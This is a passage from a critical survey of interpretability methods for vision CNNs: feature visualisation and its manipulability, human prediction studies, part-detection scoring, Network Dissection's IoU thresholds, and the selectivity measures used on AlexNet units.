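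Zhou and colleagues then asked why some objects get units and others do not, using 8,220 annotated photographs from SUN, a database of scenes. The number of units for an object class had a correlation of 0.54 with how common the class was in the photographs, and 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which that class was the most informative one. The units therefore seem to follow what is useful for classification. This makes it harder to dismiss their labels as wishful reading of pictures, but it counts against treating the units as general object detectors. An object that appears in every kind of room helps little in telling rooms apart and may get no unit, however often it occurs. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that only objects informative for the scene task will emerge.

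Finally, they compared the units' responses with the object outlines in SUN, using average precision and the Jaccard index (IoU). They describe the performance of many units as very high. I give this test more weight than the crowd labels because it uses annotated outlines and a score that falls when a unit misses part of an object. It supports the claim that many of these units mark an object's position. It does not require a unit to tell two adjoining beds apart, since a single region covering both would score just as well. The abstract says that the network performs "object localization" while recognising the scene, and that term fits the evidence better than "detectors" in the title.

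### Images made by optimisation

In photographs, dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so a unit that responds to eyes and a unit that responds to faces can have much the same top images. Sorting the photographs can't fix this, but synthetic images are meant to distinguish the two units.

The method is called activation maximisation. A unit's activation a(x) depends on the pixels x of the input, and one can calculate how a small change to each pixel would change it. The algorithm starts from random noise and repeatedly moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation:

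x ← x + η × ∂a(x)/∂x

Here η is a small step size, and a(x) is usually the unit's average activation over all positions. Left to itself, this procedure produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that excite the unit strongly. Olah and colleagues (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, compare the result to an optical illusion. To get something a person can read, one adds a preference for natural-looking images, known as a prior or regulariser. In its simplest form, the algorithm maximises

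a(x) − λ × R(x)

where R(x) is large for unnatural images and λ sets how much that counts.

One way to apply such a preference is to penalise fine detail, though this also suppresses real edges. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes remain. A third is to use a second model that has learned what photographs look like. This gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it unclear which parts came from the network under study and which from the second model, so a more lifelike picture of a dog is not necessarily better evidence that the unit responds to dogs.

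Olah and colleagues optimised an image to excite one unit in the classifier GoogLeNet (Inception V1). The result looks like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes visible. They then generated several images for the same unit together, adding a term that rewards differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and in one the curves bent the other way. The unit turned out to respond mostly to the texture of fur, and one of the photographs that excited it showed a spoon of similar colour and texture. With only the first image, they might have called the unit a dog-head detector.

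A second unit responded to several kinds of ball, and a third to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Olah and colleagues took mixtures like the third unit's as a sign that single units may not be the right things to interpret. They also warned that pushing the pictures to vary can introduce irrelevant details, such as eyes.

These examples are hand-picked, and the pictures for many other units are much harder to read. The method is also somewhat circular, because Olah and colleagues confirm their reading of a synthetic image by looking at photographs that excite the unit. If the photographs are needed anyway, one could ask why not use them alone. Their answer is that optimisation separates causes from things that merely accompany them, and the fur unit is a fair illustration. But finding cats, foxes and cars in one unit's pictures does not show that the list is complete, because the procedure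 would not reveal a fourth kind of object that excites the unit at, say, 70% of its maximum.

### When the picture is wrong

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) calls a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test images. The paper shows two ways to do this.

The first is a small circuit added to a trained classifier. Take a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. Add a unit E, trained to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. With a large constant k, the wiring amounts to this:

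B = max(0, D − k × E)

C = max(0, F − k × (1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and the new unit A equals F, which responds to feathers. During activation maximisation, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. The algorithm therefore draws a doughnut, even though A ignores doughnuts in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues used such circuits to swap the pictures of an entire layer of Inception V1, and in another version made the pictures show the Mona Lisa. Swapping the pictures lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because E had the correct value in 99.49% of test cases.

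Their second method needs no such classifier. Synthetic images usually excite units far more than any photograph does, so one can add components that output zero over the range of activations photographs produce and dominate above it. In one layer of a ResNet-50, this made the pictures for all 512 units nearly identical without changing accuracy.

Ordinary networks presumably contain no such traps, and Geirhos and colleagues present the circuits as a proof of concept, so they also tested an unmodified Inception V1. They generated pictures for units in the final layer, where each unit's correct class is known, and fed the pictures back into the network. At every layer they compared the activations with those for photographs, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The pictures scored close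 to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where the activations for a synthetic cat resembled those for a photographed cat about as little as those for a photographed pizza did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

The paper concludes that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. That seems a little broad to me, because the tests used pictures of whole classes, made with one method. A picture of what excites a dog-head unit halfway through the network might explain more. But anyone who relies on such a picture now has a reason to run the same check.

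Their theoretical result bears more directly on detection. Suppose the pictures are perfect, so that one knows exactly which image gives a unit its highest activation, which gives the lowest, and what the two values are. How well can one predict the activation f(x) for some other image x? One can always guess the midpoint:

(f_max + f_min) / 2

This guess is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of reading the pictures can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit, there is another possible unit with the same two pictures and the same two values for which the prediction is off by at least half the range on some image. No method can even guarantee to tell whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The same holds for much simpler functions, including convex ones. Exact prediction is guaranteed only in trivial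 cases, such as a constant function or a straight line in one variable.

Two units could both respond with 10 to the same picture of a dog's head and 0 to the same grey square, while one gives 9 for every other dog's head and the other gives 1. The pictures of what excites them most would be identical, but at a threshold of 5 the first unit would find all the dogs and the second almost none.

The theorem concerns what is guaranteed, and trained networks may do far better than the worst case. Several groups have tested this with human volunteers.

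### Can people predict a unit from its pictures?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people nine images that strongly excite a unit in Inception V1 and nine that excite it least. The participants then had to say which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, excited the unit more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

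With synthetic reference images, the ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time. With real photographs, they were right 92% of the time and answered almost four seconds faster. Without any reference images, they were close to chance. They did slightly better on units hand-picked for their clear pictures than on random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. A second experiment with 23 people found the same advantage for photographs, and experts did no better than lay participants.

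So the pictures carry information, but the plain photographs meant as a baseline carry more. Borowski and colleagues designed the task to get the best possible performance, using test photographs from the far ends of the unit's range, and they say the results may not hold for less extreme activations.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up, tested something closer to localisation. The researchers took a photograph that strongly excites a unit and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covering a different part. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least, and filled each with the average colour of the pixels it hid. Participants had to pick the copy that still excited the unit more, which they should be able to do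 if they know what the unit responds to and can find it in the photograph.

Crowd workers were right about 67% of the time with synthetic images, about as often with real photographs, and 60% of the time with no reference images at all. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have given 63%. The two lead authors also took the test and did only slightly better than the crowd workers. A square of fixed size is a crude way to cover part of an image, and some units were much easier than others. Still, seeing a unit's pictures helped people very little in judging which part of a given photograph drives it.

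In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) later questioned the scores in the first kind of task. They repeated it for two networks but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what excites it. Performance should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. The participants could apparently still use the least activating images to rule out one of the answers. Some of the success in earlier studies may therefore have come from participants knowing what a unit does not respond to.

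Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two other tasks. Participants saw nine photographs with heat maps of where a feature responds, along with a synthetic image. They then either clicked where they expected a response in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The analysis covered 377 people and six vision transformers. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the networks' median scores for clicking ranged from 71 to 86, with the highest for a network trained on ordinary image labels. People can evidently learn where a feature will respond when they see its heat maps as well as its top images.

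This is encouraging for the position sense of "detector", but the results do not carry over directly to units in convolutional networks, because the features were combinations of activations that a separate algorithm extracted from transformers. The study also scored each click against the feature's own heat map, so a participant who correctly expects a response on a dog's nose gets a full score whether or not anything in the network marks the rest of the dog.

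Newer methods may also produce clearer pictures. *VITAL* (2025) tested one such method with 58 participants, who rated how well pictures matched a given word, rated how well pictures of an inner unit matched the photographs that excite it most, and described pictures in their own words. That method's pictures did best, leading by more than 0.2 in the median similarity score for the descriptions. The second task is the relevant one for part detectors, but it uses the top photographs as the standard, so even a picture that matches them perfectly will lack anything the photographs leave out.

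### Further down the list

The largest of these studies, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), also looked at weaker responses. It collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks from people choosing between two photographs. With extreme test photographs and real reference images, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Bigger networks and larger training sets did not improve accuracy.

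For two of the networks, they then made the task harder by taking the test photographs from less extreme parts of each unit's activation range while keeping the same reference images. Performance dropped steeply even at the 99th percentile of activation, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance. With real photographs as references, it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes were not necessarily easy to predict at these lower activations.

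This result supports only cautious conclusions about detectors. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a unit that responded to every member of one class and to nothing else would respond to about one image in a thousand. A photograph at the 99th percentile of its activations would not contain the object, and people could not be expected to predict the unit's response to it from pictures of the object. This objection is much weaker for a feature that many classes share, such as fur or a dog's face. Zimmermann and colleagues also found that activations tail off smoothly, with no separate cluster of strong responses. One might expect such a cluster if a unit worked like a switch for its object.

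As we saw with the monarch unit, we can learn little from a unit's top images about its recall or its precision further down the ranking. If 10,000 of 200,000 photographs show a lamp, a top 60 that all show lamps includes only 0.6% of the lamp photographs, and photographs without lamps could begin at rank 61.

The list also doesn't show how many lamps there are. If each photograph is ranked by its strongest response, a second lamp in the same room doesn't change the rank. Synthetic images can be misleading about number too, because an algorithm that maximises the average activation over all positions can raise that average by repeating a pattern across the image. Five dog faces in such an image may therefore reflect the averaging more than the unit's response to dogs, and they are not evidence that the unit would give five separate peaks for five real faces.

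The pictures also don't show how far an object extends. A synthetic image has no true outline to compare with the response. In a photograph, researchers can mark the region that excited the unit, as Zhou and colleagues did, but comparing that region with the outline of the whole object requires labelled data.

### The case for looking anyway

Defenders of these pictures can concede most of this, because they value the pictures mainly as a source of ideas. *Zoom In*, a later article from Olah's group, argues for studying networks unit by unit, as a biologist studies cells, and reports that even units that looked inscrutable at first became understandable. It traces the connections by which a network assembles a dog head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. Researchers would look for such connections only after suspecting that a unit responds to snouts. *Curve Detectors*, from the same line of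 work, acknowledges that researchers disagree about whether units track meaningful properties of images, and treats this as a question to settle by studying particular units in detail.

Pictures of what excites a unit can reveal faults in a network's design, and a separate measurement can show whether a change fixes them. Zeiler and Fergus made such pictures for the first two layers of an AlexNet-style network. They noticed that the first layer had few filters for patterns of medium fineness and that the second showed artefacts from the large steps between filter positions. They shrank the first-layer filters from 11 to 7 pixels and halved the step from 4 to 2, and classification improved.

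Despite their criticism of feature visualisation, Geirhos and colleagues recommend using it in much the same way, to explore and not to confirm. They advise always combining it with other methods, such as dataset examples, though they note that people can manipulate those too. The fur unit is an example of how this can work. The first picture suggested that the unit responded to a dog's head, further pictures cast doubt on that reading, and a photograph of a spoon gave strong reason to question it.

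On this view, "lamp detector" is a guess prompted by a picture, and it is useful because it can be proved wrong. If the guess is right, the unit should also respond to lamps that nobody selected for it, including small ones and ones that are switched off, but not to the rest of the room.

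## Tests against hand-labelled parts and objects

To check whether a "lamp detector" responds to lamps in images that weren't chosen for it, researchers need photographs in which people have already marked every lamp. They can then count the lamps the unit misses as well as those it finds. Two large studies used this kind of labelling. One treated units as detectors of object parts and scored their boxes, and the other compared activation maps with the outlines of more than a thousand concepts.

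### From peaks to boxes

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, scored units by nearly the same rules used to score object detectors. They used PASCAL-Part, a dataset of objects with outlined parts, and fitted a box around each outline. They merged labels such as front and back wheels and dropped tiny or rare parts, which left 105 kinds of part from 16 object classes. Their main network was an AlexNet trained first on ImageNet labels and then on object boxes.

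A filter's activation map for a cow usually has several local peaks. Each peak, however weak, becomes a candidate box, with its activation as the confidence. The box starts out as the peak's receptive field. In the fifth and last convolutional layer, the receptive field is a square that covers most of the cow, so it rarely fits an ear or a leg.

A regressor then adjusts the box. It is a small linear model, and each pair of filter and part has its own. Let γ be a list of numbers holding the position of the peak and the 3-by-3 block of activations around it. The new box has

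centre = (x + w₁·γ, y + w₂·γ), width = w₃·γ, height = w₄·γ

where (x, y) is the centre of the receptive field. The weights w₁ to w₄ come from fitting the model to labelled boxes of the part, with strong peaks counting for more. Non-maximum suppression then removes duplicates, and a box counts as correct if its IoU with a labelled part is at least 0.4.

A single filter may respond only to wheels seen from the side, so Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also looked for filters that work well together. The fifth layer's 256 filters form too many subsets to try them all, so the team used a genetic algorithm. It starts with 200 random subsets of about five filters each, scores each subset by the AP of its pooled boxes, then recombines and mutates the better ones for 100 generations.

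The test was easy by design. The network received the true box of each object, cropped and stretched to a fixed size, so the filters for cow heads were never tested on a field or a horse. Much of an ordinary detector's task is finding the cow, which this test did not require. The test also used images the network had trained on.

| Source of the boxes (fifth layer) | mAP over 105 parts |
|---|---|
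| Best single filter for each part, receptive field as box | 6.1 |
| Best single filter, box adjusted by the regressor | 19.0 |
| Several of the best single filters, pooled | 18.8 |
| Combination chosen by the genetic algorithm | 24.2 |
| All 256 filters, pooled | 9.2 |

### How much the regressor contributes

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues argue that a filter counts as a "part detector" if it always peaks at the same place relative to the part, even when its receptive field has the wrong shape. On that view, the regressor only corrects the shape, and 19.0 is the fair score. This is reasonable for small parts, where the uncorrected square receptive field is far too big.

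But the regressor also receives the position of the peak within the object's box. Cow torsos lie in much the same place in every cow box, so a linear model can learn to put a torso-sized box there almost regardless of what the filter responds to. The first-layer results suggest that this happens. These filters cover 11 by 11 pixels and respond to simple edges and colours, yet with the regressor the best of them reaches 43.1 AP for cow torsos and 73.0 for bottle bodies. The best fifth-layer filters score 65.2 and 81.0. Most of the score for these two parts can therefore be reached without any unit that responds to them.

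Heads and wheels give better evidence. AP for a person's head rises from 6.6 with the best first-layer filter to 58.2 with the best fifth-layer filter, and AP for bicycle wheels rises from 14.2 to 57.1. The genetic algorithm found no other filters worth adding to the fifth-layer head filter. The regressor had the same advantages in both layers, so the improvement must come from the filters.

A fixed rule for turning the network's maps into boxes gave 6.1 mAP, and a rule learned from hand-drawn boxes gave three times as much. This is relevant to the argument that a network has already detected an object if that conversion is trivial. The fixed rule was crude, though, because it used one box size for every part.

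The combinations show that different filters respond to different views of the same part. Pooling the highest-scoring filters does not help, because they tend to find the same instances, and pooling all 256 adds many false positives. The genetic algorithm avoids both problems by using the labelled parts to choose which filters to combine, but a classifier trained on image labels has no part labels to use.

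### Which parts have a detector?

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues count a part as emerging in the network if the best combination of filters exceeds 30 AP, a threshold they call generous. Only 34 of the 105 parts pass. If they ignore false positives and require only recall above 50%, 71 pass. So for at least 37 parts, some combination of filters detects more than half of the instances but responds to so many other things that its AP is 30 or below.

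Combinations of filters detect large parts best, reaching 72.3 AP for horse torsos and 59.1 for cat heads, but 6.6 for horse ears and 2.6 for human feet. Across all parts, AP correlates with the part's size relative to the object (0.7) and with how far the classification score drops when the part is blacked out (0.65). Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues take the second correlation as evidence that networks learn the parts they need for recognition. That may well be right, but large parts also matter more for recognition (a correlation of 0.87), so these figures alone do not show whether size or importance explains the higher AP.

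Two expert annotators then checked what share of filters respond to any object part, including parts that PASCAL-Part leaves out. They looked at each filter's ten strongest responses within each object class, and named a concept if at least seven of the ten showed it. On average, 7% of the filters matched a part of a given class, 3% matched a background such as grass, and 10% matched something else, such as a colour or half of a part. Most matched nothing the annotators could name. One filter matched wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats.

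By this test, 59 of the 105 labelled parts had a matching filter, and 35 of those had failed the AP test. The annotators saw only the strongest responses, where false alarms are rare, and nobody checked whether the filter's box fitted the part. Units therefore look considerably more like detectors when judged by their top images than when scored on every instance.

The proportion of filters that match a part is much higher among those that matter most to the classification. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set each filter's map to zero in turn and measured how far the score for the correct class fell. On average, only nine of the 256 filters made a clear difference for a given class, and 40% of those matched a part. Examining the most influential filters therefore turns up many part filters, which may explain why earlier work based on a few pictures gave a stronger impression that filters detect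 parts. Even so, 18% of the influential filters matched nothing nameable, and another 30% mostly matched fragments or groups of parts.

### Image labels or boxes?

The main network had been trained on object boxes, so its part filters might have resulted from detection training. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore ran the same test on an AlexNet trained only on ImageNet labels. This AlexNet's filter combinations scored 23.2 mAP, compared with 24.2 for the network tuned on boxes, but it scored slightly higher in the third and fourth layers.

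Nearly all of what the test measures therefore comes from learning to classify images. An AlexNet trained only on the object boxes of PASCAL VOC scored 18.2, so the boxes did not make up for having far fewer images. Tuning on boxes helped the deeper VGG-16 more, raising its score from 22.1 with image labels alone to 26.1.

This comparison is the study's best evidence that classification produces part-like filters, but it is weaker evidence that a classifier detects objects. Every network received the true object boxes and a regressor trained on part boxes, so two networks could score the same and still differ greatly in how well they find a cow in an image.

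### Matching points between photographs

Long, Zhang and Darrell (2014), in *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?*, tested whether a classifier's maps preserve position. Their test did not require any single unit to stand for a part. They used keypoints, which are points people have marked on objects, such as a cat's nose or left eye. They took activations from a network similar to AlexNet, trained only on ImageNet labels, and compared them with SIFT, an older, hand-designed way of describing small image patches.

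The first task was to warp one photograph onto another of the same class so that similar features lined up, then check where the keypoints landed. A keypoint was correct if its distance from the labelled position was at most a tenth of the longer side of the object's box. The network's features got 24.9% right and SIFT 24.7%, while copying the points without any alignment got 19.9%. In the second task, a linear classifier identified each keypoint from the features at its position. It was right 56% of the time with the network's best layer and 51% with SIFT. The third task was to find each keypoint within the object's true box, with some help from the most similar training image. The network's features got 42.5% right and SIFT 28.4%.

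Neighbouring positions on the maps were 16 pixels apart, and each activation in the fourth layer could depend on an area 131 pixels wide. Even so, the responses of the keypoint classifiers often peaked less than 16 pixels from the true point. The features had evidently kept some information about position despite large receptive fields and training on whole-image labels.

It is less clear whether single units detect parts. Long and colleagues found keypoints by combining 2,304 values, from all 256 channels at nine neighbouring positions, with weights they trained on labelled keypoints. The position of an eye could therefore be encoded in a pattern across many channels, even if no single channel detects eyes.

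### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared each unit's activation map with labelled regions instead of boxes. They merged several datasets into one, Broden, which labels 584 kinds of object and 234 kinds of part, as well as scenes, materials, textures and colours. Annotators had labelled most of the objects and parts pixel by pixel.

For each unit k, the method first collects the activations at every position in every image. It sets a threshold T(k) that only the top 0.5% of them exceed:

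P(a(k) > T(k)) = 0.005

It then enlarges each activation map to the size of its image and marks the region M(k, x) where the map of image x reaches the threshold. If L(c, x) is the labelled region for concept c, the score is

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(k, x) ∩ L(c, x)| / Σ |M(k, x) ∪ L(c, x)|

with both sums running over all images that carry labels of the same category as c. The unit takes the label with the highest IoU, and Bau and colleagues call it a detector for that concept if the score exceeds 0.04.

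This improves on sorting images. If a photograph contains a lamp and there is no response, the lamp's whole area is added to the denominator, which lowers the score. A response on the curtains lowers it too. Human raters also agreed fairly well with the method's labels in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, accepting 71% of them as descriptions of the strongest responses, compared with 91% of labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the method's labels, compared with 82% of those written by people.

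Feucht and Bau (2024) describe a later version in the course notes *Neuron Interpretation*. This version uses the top 1% of activations, replaces the hand-drawn outlines with those of a segmentation network, and includes experiments that switch units off.

### What an overlap of 0.04 means

The usual threshold for a correct box is 0.5, more than twelve times the 0.04 that Bau and colleagues use. Their only defence of 0.04 is that other values change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. That is enough for comparing networks, which was their aim, but it does not show that a unit with a score of 0.04 finds its object.

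Suppose a concept and the unit's marked regions each cover about 0.5% of all pixels. An IoU of 0.04 then means that about 8% of the marked pixels lie on the concept, and these cover about 8% of it. Marking pixels at random would give an IoU of about 0.0025. The unit's IoU is sixteen times higher, but about 92% of the pixels it marks still lie outside the concept.

If the concept covers 10% of all pixels, the unit's IoU cannot exceed 0.05, because the unit can mark only about 0.5% of pixels, even if they all lie on the concept. This ceiling is a good reason for a low cut-off, though Bau and colleagues do not mention it. It also means that a score just above 0.04 can belong to a unit that marks a small area almost entirely on the concept or to one whose marked pixels nearly all miss it.

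A unit that consistently marked only the dog's head, as in the garden photograph (IoU 0.12), would count as a dog detector in this test. Gale and colleagues later counted the hits and false alarms of units that dissection had labelled "bus".

More elaborate labels do not raise the overlap by much. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, describe units with formulas of up to three concepts, such as "white cat or dog". They divided the activations of each of 512 units in a scene classifier into five ranges and searched for the best formula for each range. For the strongest activations, the average IoU with human outlines was 0.07. Only 18% of the area with these activations lay inside the region that the formula named, and the activations covered 14% of that region. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points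 out that the usual search may miss the best formula, so the true maximum overlap could be somewhat higher.

### Detectors by layer and by task

Bau and colleagues learned more from comparing layers and networks than from any single score. In AlexNet, most of the labels in the first two layers are for colours and textures, and labels for objects and parts become common in the fifth. Deeper networks have units for more distinct concepts, with ResNet ahead of VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained to classify scenes have units for more concepts than networks trained to classify objects.

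Networks trained without human labels, for instance to solve jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, have many texture units and few object units. A network trained to colour black-and-white pictures has almost no colour units, presumably because its input had no colour. Bau and colleagues suggest that units come to represent whatever is useful for the training task, much as Zhou and colleagues had found with lamps and beds.

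Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' scene classifier scored only 18.1 mAP on parts, five points below the object classifier. This seems to be the opposite result for scenes, but the two tests measure different things. A scene classifier can benefit from a unit that detects beds, but benefits little from one that finds a cat's ears within the bounding box around the cat. Broden also takes many of its labels from pictures of scenes. Which network has more "detectors" therefore depends a good deal on what they have to detect in the test.

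Another experiment, by Bau and colleagues, tested whether individual units match concepts better than random combinations of units do. They used a rotation to replace the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier with 256 random mixtures of them. The rotation preserved all the information in the layer, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%.

Yet a network that undoes the rotation in its next step classifies exactly as well as before. Batch normalisation, a common training technique, also reduced the number of detectors considerably, while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. A network can evidently classify images with few units that match a named concept, so the number of such units is a poor measure of how much it can recognise or locate.

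### Whiskers labelled "cat"

The main complaint about Network Dissection is that it mislabels units. For one unit in an early layer of Inception V1, its best match is "cat", but the unit appears to respond to left-pointing whiskers. Many other units in the same layer look like curve or boundary detectors but get weak matches with whole objects, which such an early layer probably could not recognise.

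If a unit marks the whiskers of every cat and nothing else, and the whiskers make up 5% of each cat's area, its IoU with "cat" is 0.05. That is enough for the unit to be labelled "cat", and if the label set has no entry for whiskers, no better match can replace that label.

The unit labelled "cat" would find most cats that face the camera, and its activation would peak on the cats. Contrary to what a reader would expect from that label, it would fail on a cat seen from behind and might respond to any bundle of thin, parallel lines.

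In other cases it is hard to say which label is wrong. Human annotators called one unit in a scene classifier a window detector, while Network Dissection matched it with a chequered texture. Another unit was labelled "crosswalk" by Network Dissection and "horizontal lines" by the annotators. Testing the first unit on photographs of plain windows, or of chequered cloth with no window in view, would help to settle which label fits it.

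### Testing the scores

Researchers have used many different scores to judge whether a label fits a unit. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 of them. They begin with a unit that responds only to pets and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit responds to the first three. (Their paper swaps the names "precision" and "recall", because it treats the label as a prediction of the response. The table uses the standard sense, in which the response predicts the object.)

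| Label for the unit | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision is perfect for "animal", which is too broad, and recall is perfect for "dog", which is too narrow. Only IoU singles out "pet".

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. In one, they took the correct label for a unit and randomly removed it from half of the images that carried it. In the other, they randomly added the label to enough other images to double the number that carried it. A sound score should fall in both tests. Precision did not fall for any unit when they added labels, because it depends only on the images that activate the unit. Recall fell for only 46% of the units when they removed labels.

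Five of the 18 scores passed both tests: IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall), two kinds of correlation, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which is closely related to AP. Most of the others fail when a concept is rare, and nearly all objects are rare in a varied set of images.

These results are evidence against relying on crowd ratings of top images, as Zhou and colleagues did, because such ratings in effect measure only precision. They support using IoU, as Network Dissection does, and AP, as the study of parts does. But the tests check only whether a worse label gets a lower score, and they give no reason to think that an IoU threshold of 0.04 is high enough. Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient.

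Weaker scores are still in use. *LINE* (2026) evaluates its labels with CoSy, a benchmark that generates pictures of a concept and compares a unit's responses to them with its responses to random pictures. CoSy summarises the comparison with two scores, both of which had failed one of the tests. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) also measures the average response to generated pictures but adds other measures, because a unit may respond strongly to many different prompts.

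*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) confirms a unit's label if at least 80% of new pictures of the concept activate the unit. One confirmed unit, labelled "snowy mountain", responded to 95% of new pictures of snowy mountains but also to 53% of pictures of other things.

There is also the question of how many labelled images a reliable score needs. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive error bounds for several scores. Let m be the number of images in which the unit responds, the concept appears, or both. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured IoU is then within

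r = √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

of its true value. For δ = 0.05 and m = 100, r is about 0.14, more than three times the cut-off in Network Dissection. Bringing it down to 0.02 would take about 4,600 images. The bound is a worst case and applies to whole images, whereas Network Dissection counts pixels, so its actual errors may be much smaller. Still, Broden requires only ten images for a label, and a match with one of its rarest concepts deserves little trust.

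Yan and colleagues also checked how stable the labels are by relabelling the units of a ResNet-50 on each of 100 random resamples of the images. Network Dissection gave steadier labels than CLIP-Dissect, which takes its labels from a model trained on images and text and does not use outlines. They suggest that the location information explains the difference.

A good score does not guarantee a good label. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers whether a unit's label applied to images from across its whole activation range, then correlated the answers with the activations. For 100 random units in the last block of a ResNet-50, the best of five labelling methods reached an average correlation of about 0.2. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation in a unit's response. Mistakes by the workers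 probably lowered the figure, but a short label still leaves out much of what most of these units do.

### Concepts without a label

Each of these tests can confirm only the concepts in its label set. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score badly if it matches something people would recognise but Broden lacks. The crowd study gives a likely example. In an automatic comparison before the work with people, Network Dissection's labels for the ResNet-50 had an average correlation of 0.12 with the activations, half that of the best method. The researchers suspect this is because Broden lacks the animal species that an ImageNet classifier has to tell apart.

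Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found the same limit with parts. Their annotators named 29 parts that had a matching filter but do not appear in PASCAL-Part, including bicycle spokes, car grilles and the necks of bottles. A low detector count can therefore result from missing labels as well as missing units. Yan and colleagues prove a guarantee for their set of likely labels, but it also assumes that the right concept is among the candidates.

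Only output units have a known correct label, because training assigns each one a class. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) notes that a proposed label can be compared with the correct one only in the output layer, not even in the layer just before it.

La Rosa and Gilpin try to remove the limit by letting the user type in any list of concepts, which a segmentation model then outlines. Someone could add "whiskers" and see whether it fits a filter better than "cat" does. The person must still think of whiskers, and the model must outline them correctly. Such a list would not help much with the filter that responded to wheels, legs and paws unless somebody found a word for what they have in common.

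## Hits and false alarms of single units

A class label contains less information about a photograph than an outline does, but ImageNet has labels for more than a million photographs, enough to count a unit's hits, misses and false alarms at every level of response. Gale and colleagues did this for AlexNet, which many earlier studies of single units had used.

The network correctly classified 721,536 of about 1.3 million photographs, and the analysis used only these. It covered the responses of 5,210 randomly chosen units: 233 in the last convolutional layer, 2,738 in the first fully connected layer and 2,239 in the second. Excluding the misclassified photographs probably improved the units' results, if it had any effect. Units in fully connected layers have no activation map, so at best they can indicate that an object is present.

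### Measures that disagree

The simplest measure is precision, the share of the 60 images activating a unit most strongly that belong to the most common class among them. It approximates the measure used earlier by Zhou and colleagues, who counted a unit as a detector if it scored above 75%.

A second measure compares average responses. Write μ(A) for a unit's mean response to images of class A and μ(not A) for its mean response to all other images. Then:

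selectivity index = (μ(A) − μ(not A)) / (μ(A) + μ(not A))

The index comes from *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), which modelled it on indices from neuroscience. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) explains that it runs from 0, for a unit with the same average response to every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one class. At 0.9, a unit's average response to its preferred class is 19 times its average response to everything else.

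Recall at perfect precision is the share of a class's images that activate the unit more than any image outside the class. A grandmother cell would score 1. Gale and colleagues also computed recall at 95% precision, which allows a few false alarms.

The last measure, informedness, uses specificity, the share of images outside the class that stay below the threshold:

informedness = recall + specificity − 1 = recall − false-alarm rate

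A unit that responds at random scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. For each unit, Gale and colleagues took the class and threshold that gave the highest score.

These measures often give different results for the same unit. In the second fully connected layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The table shows the units with the highest index and the highest precision in each layer. Its precision figures use the top 100 images instead of the top 60.

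| Layer | Chosen for | Selectivity index | Precision, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional | Index | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Last convolutional | Precision | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| First fully connected | Index | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| First fully connected | Precision | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Second fully connected | Index | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| Second fully connected | Precision | 0.90 | 0.97 |

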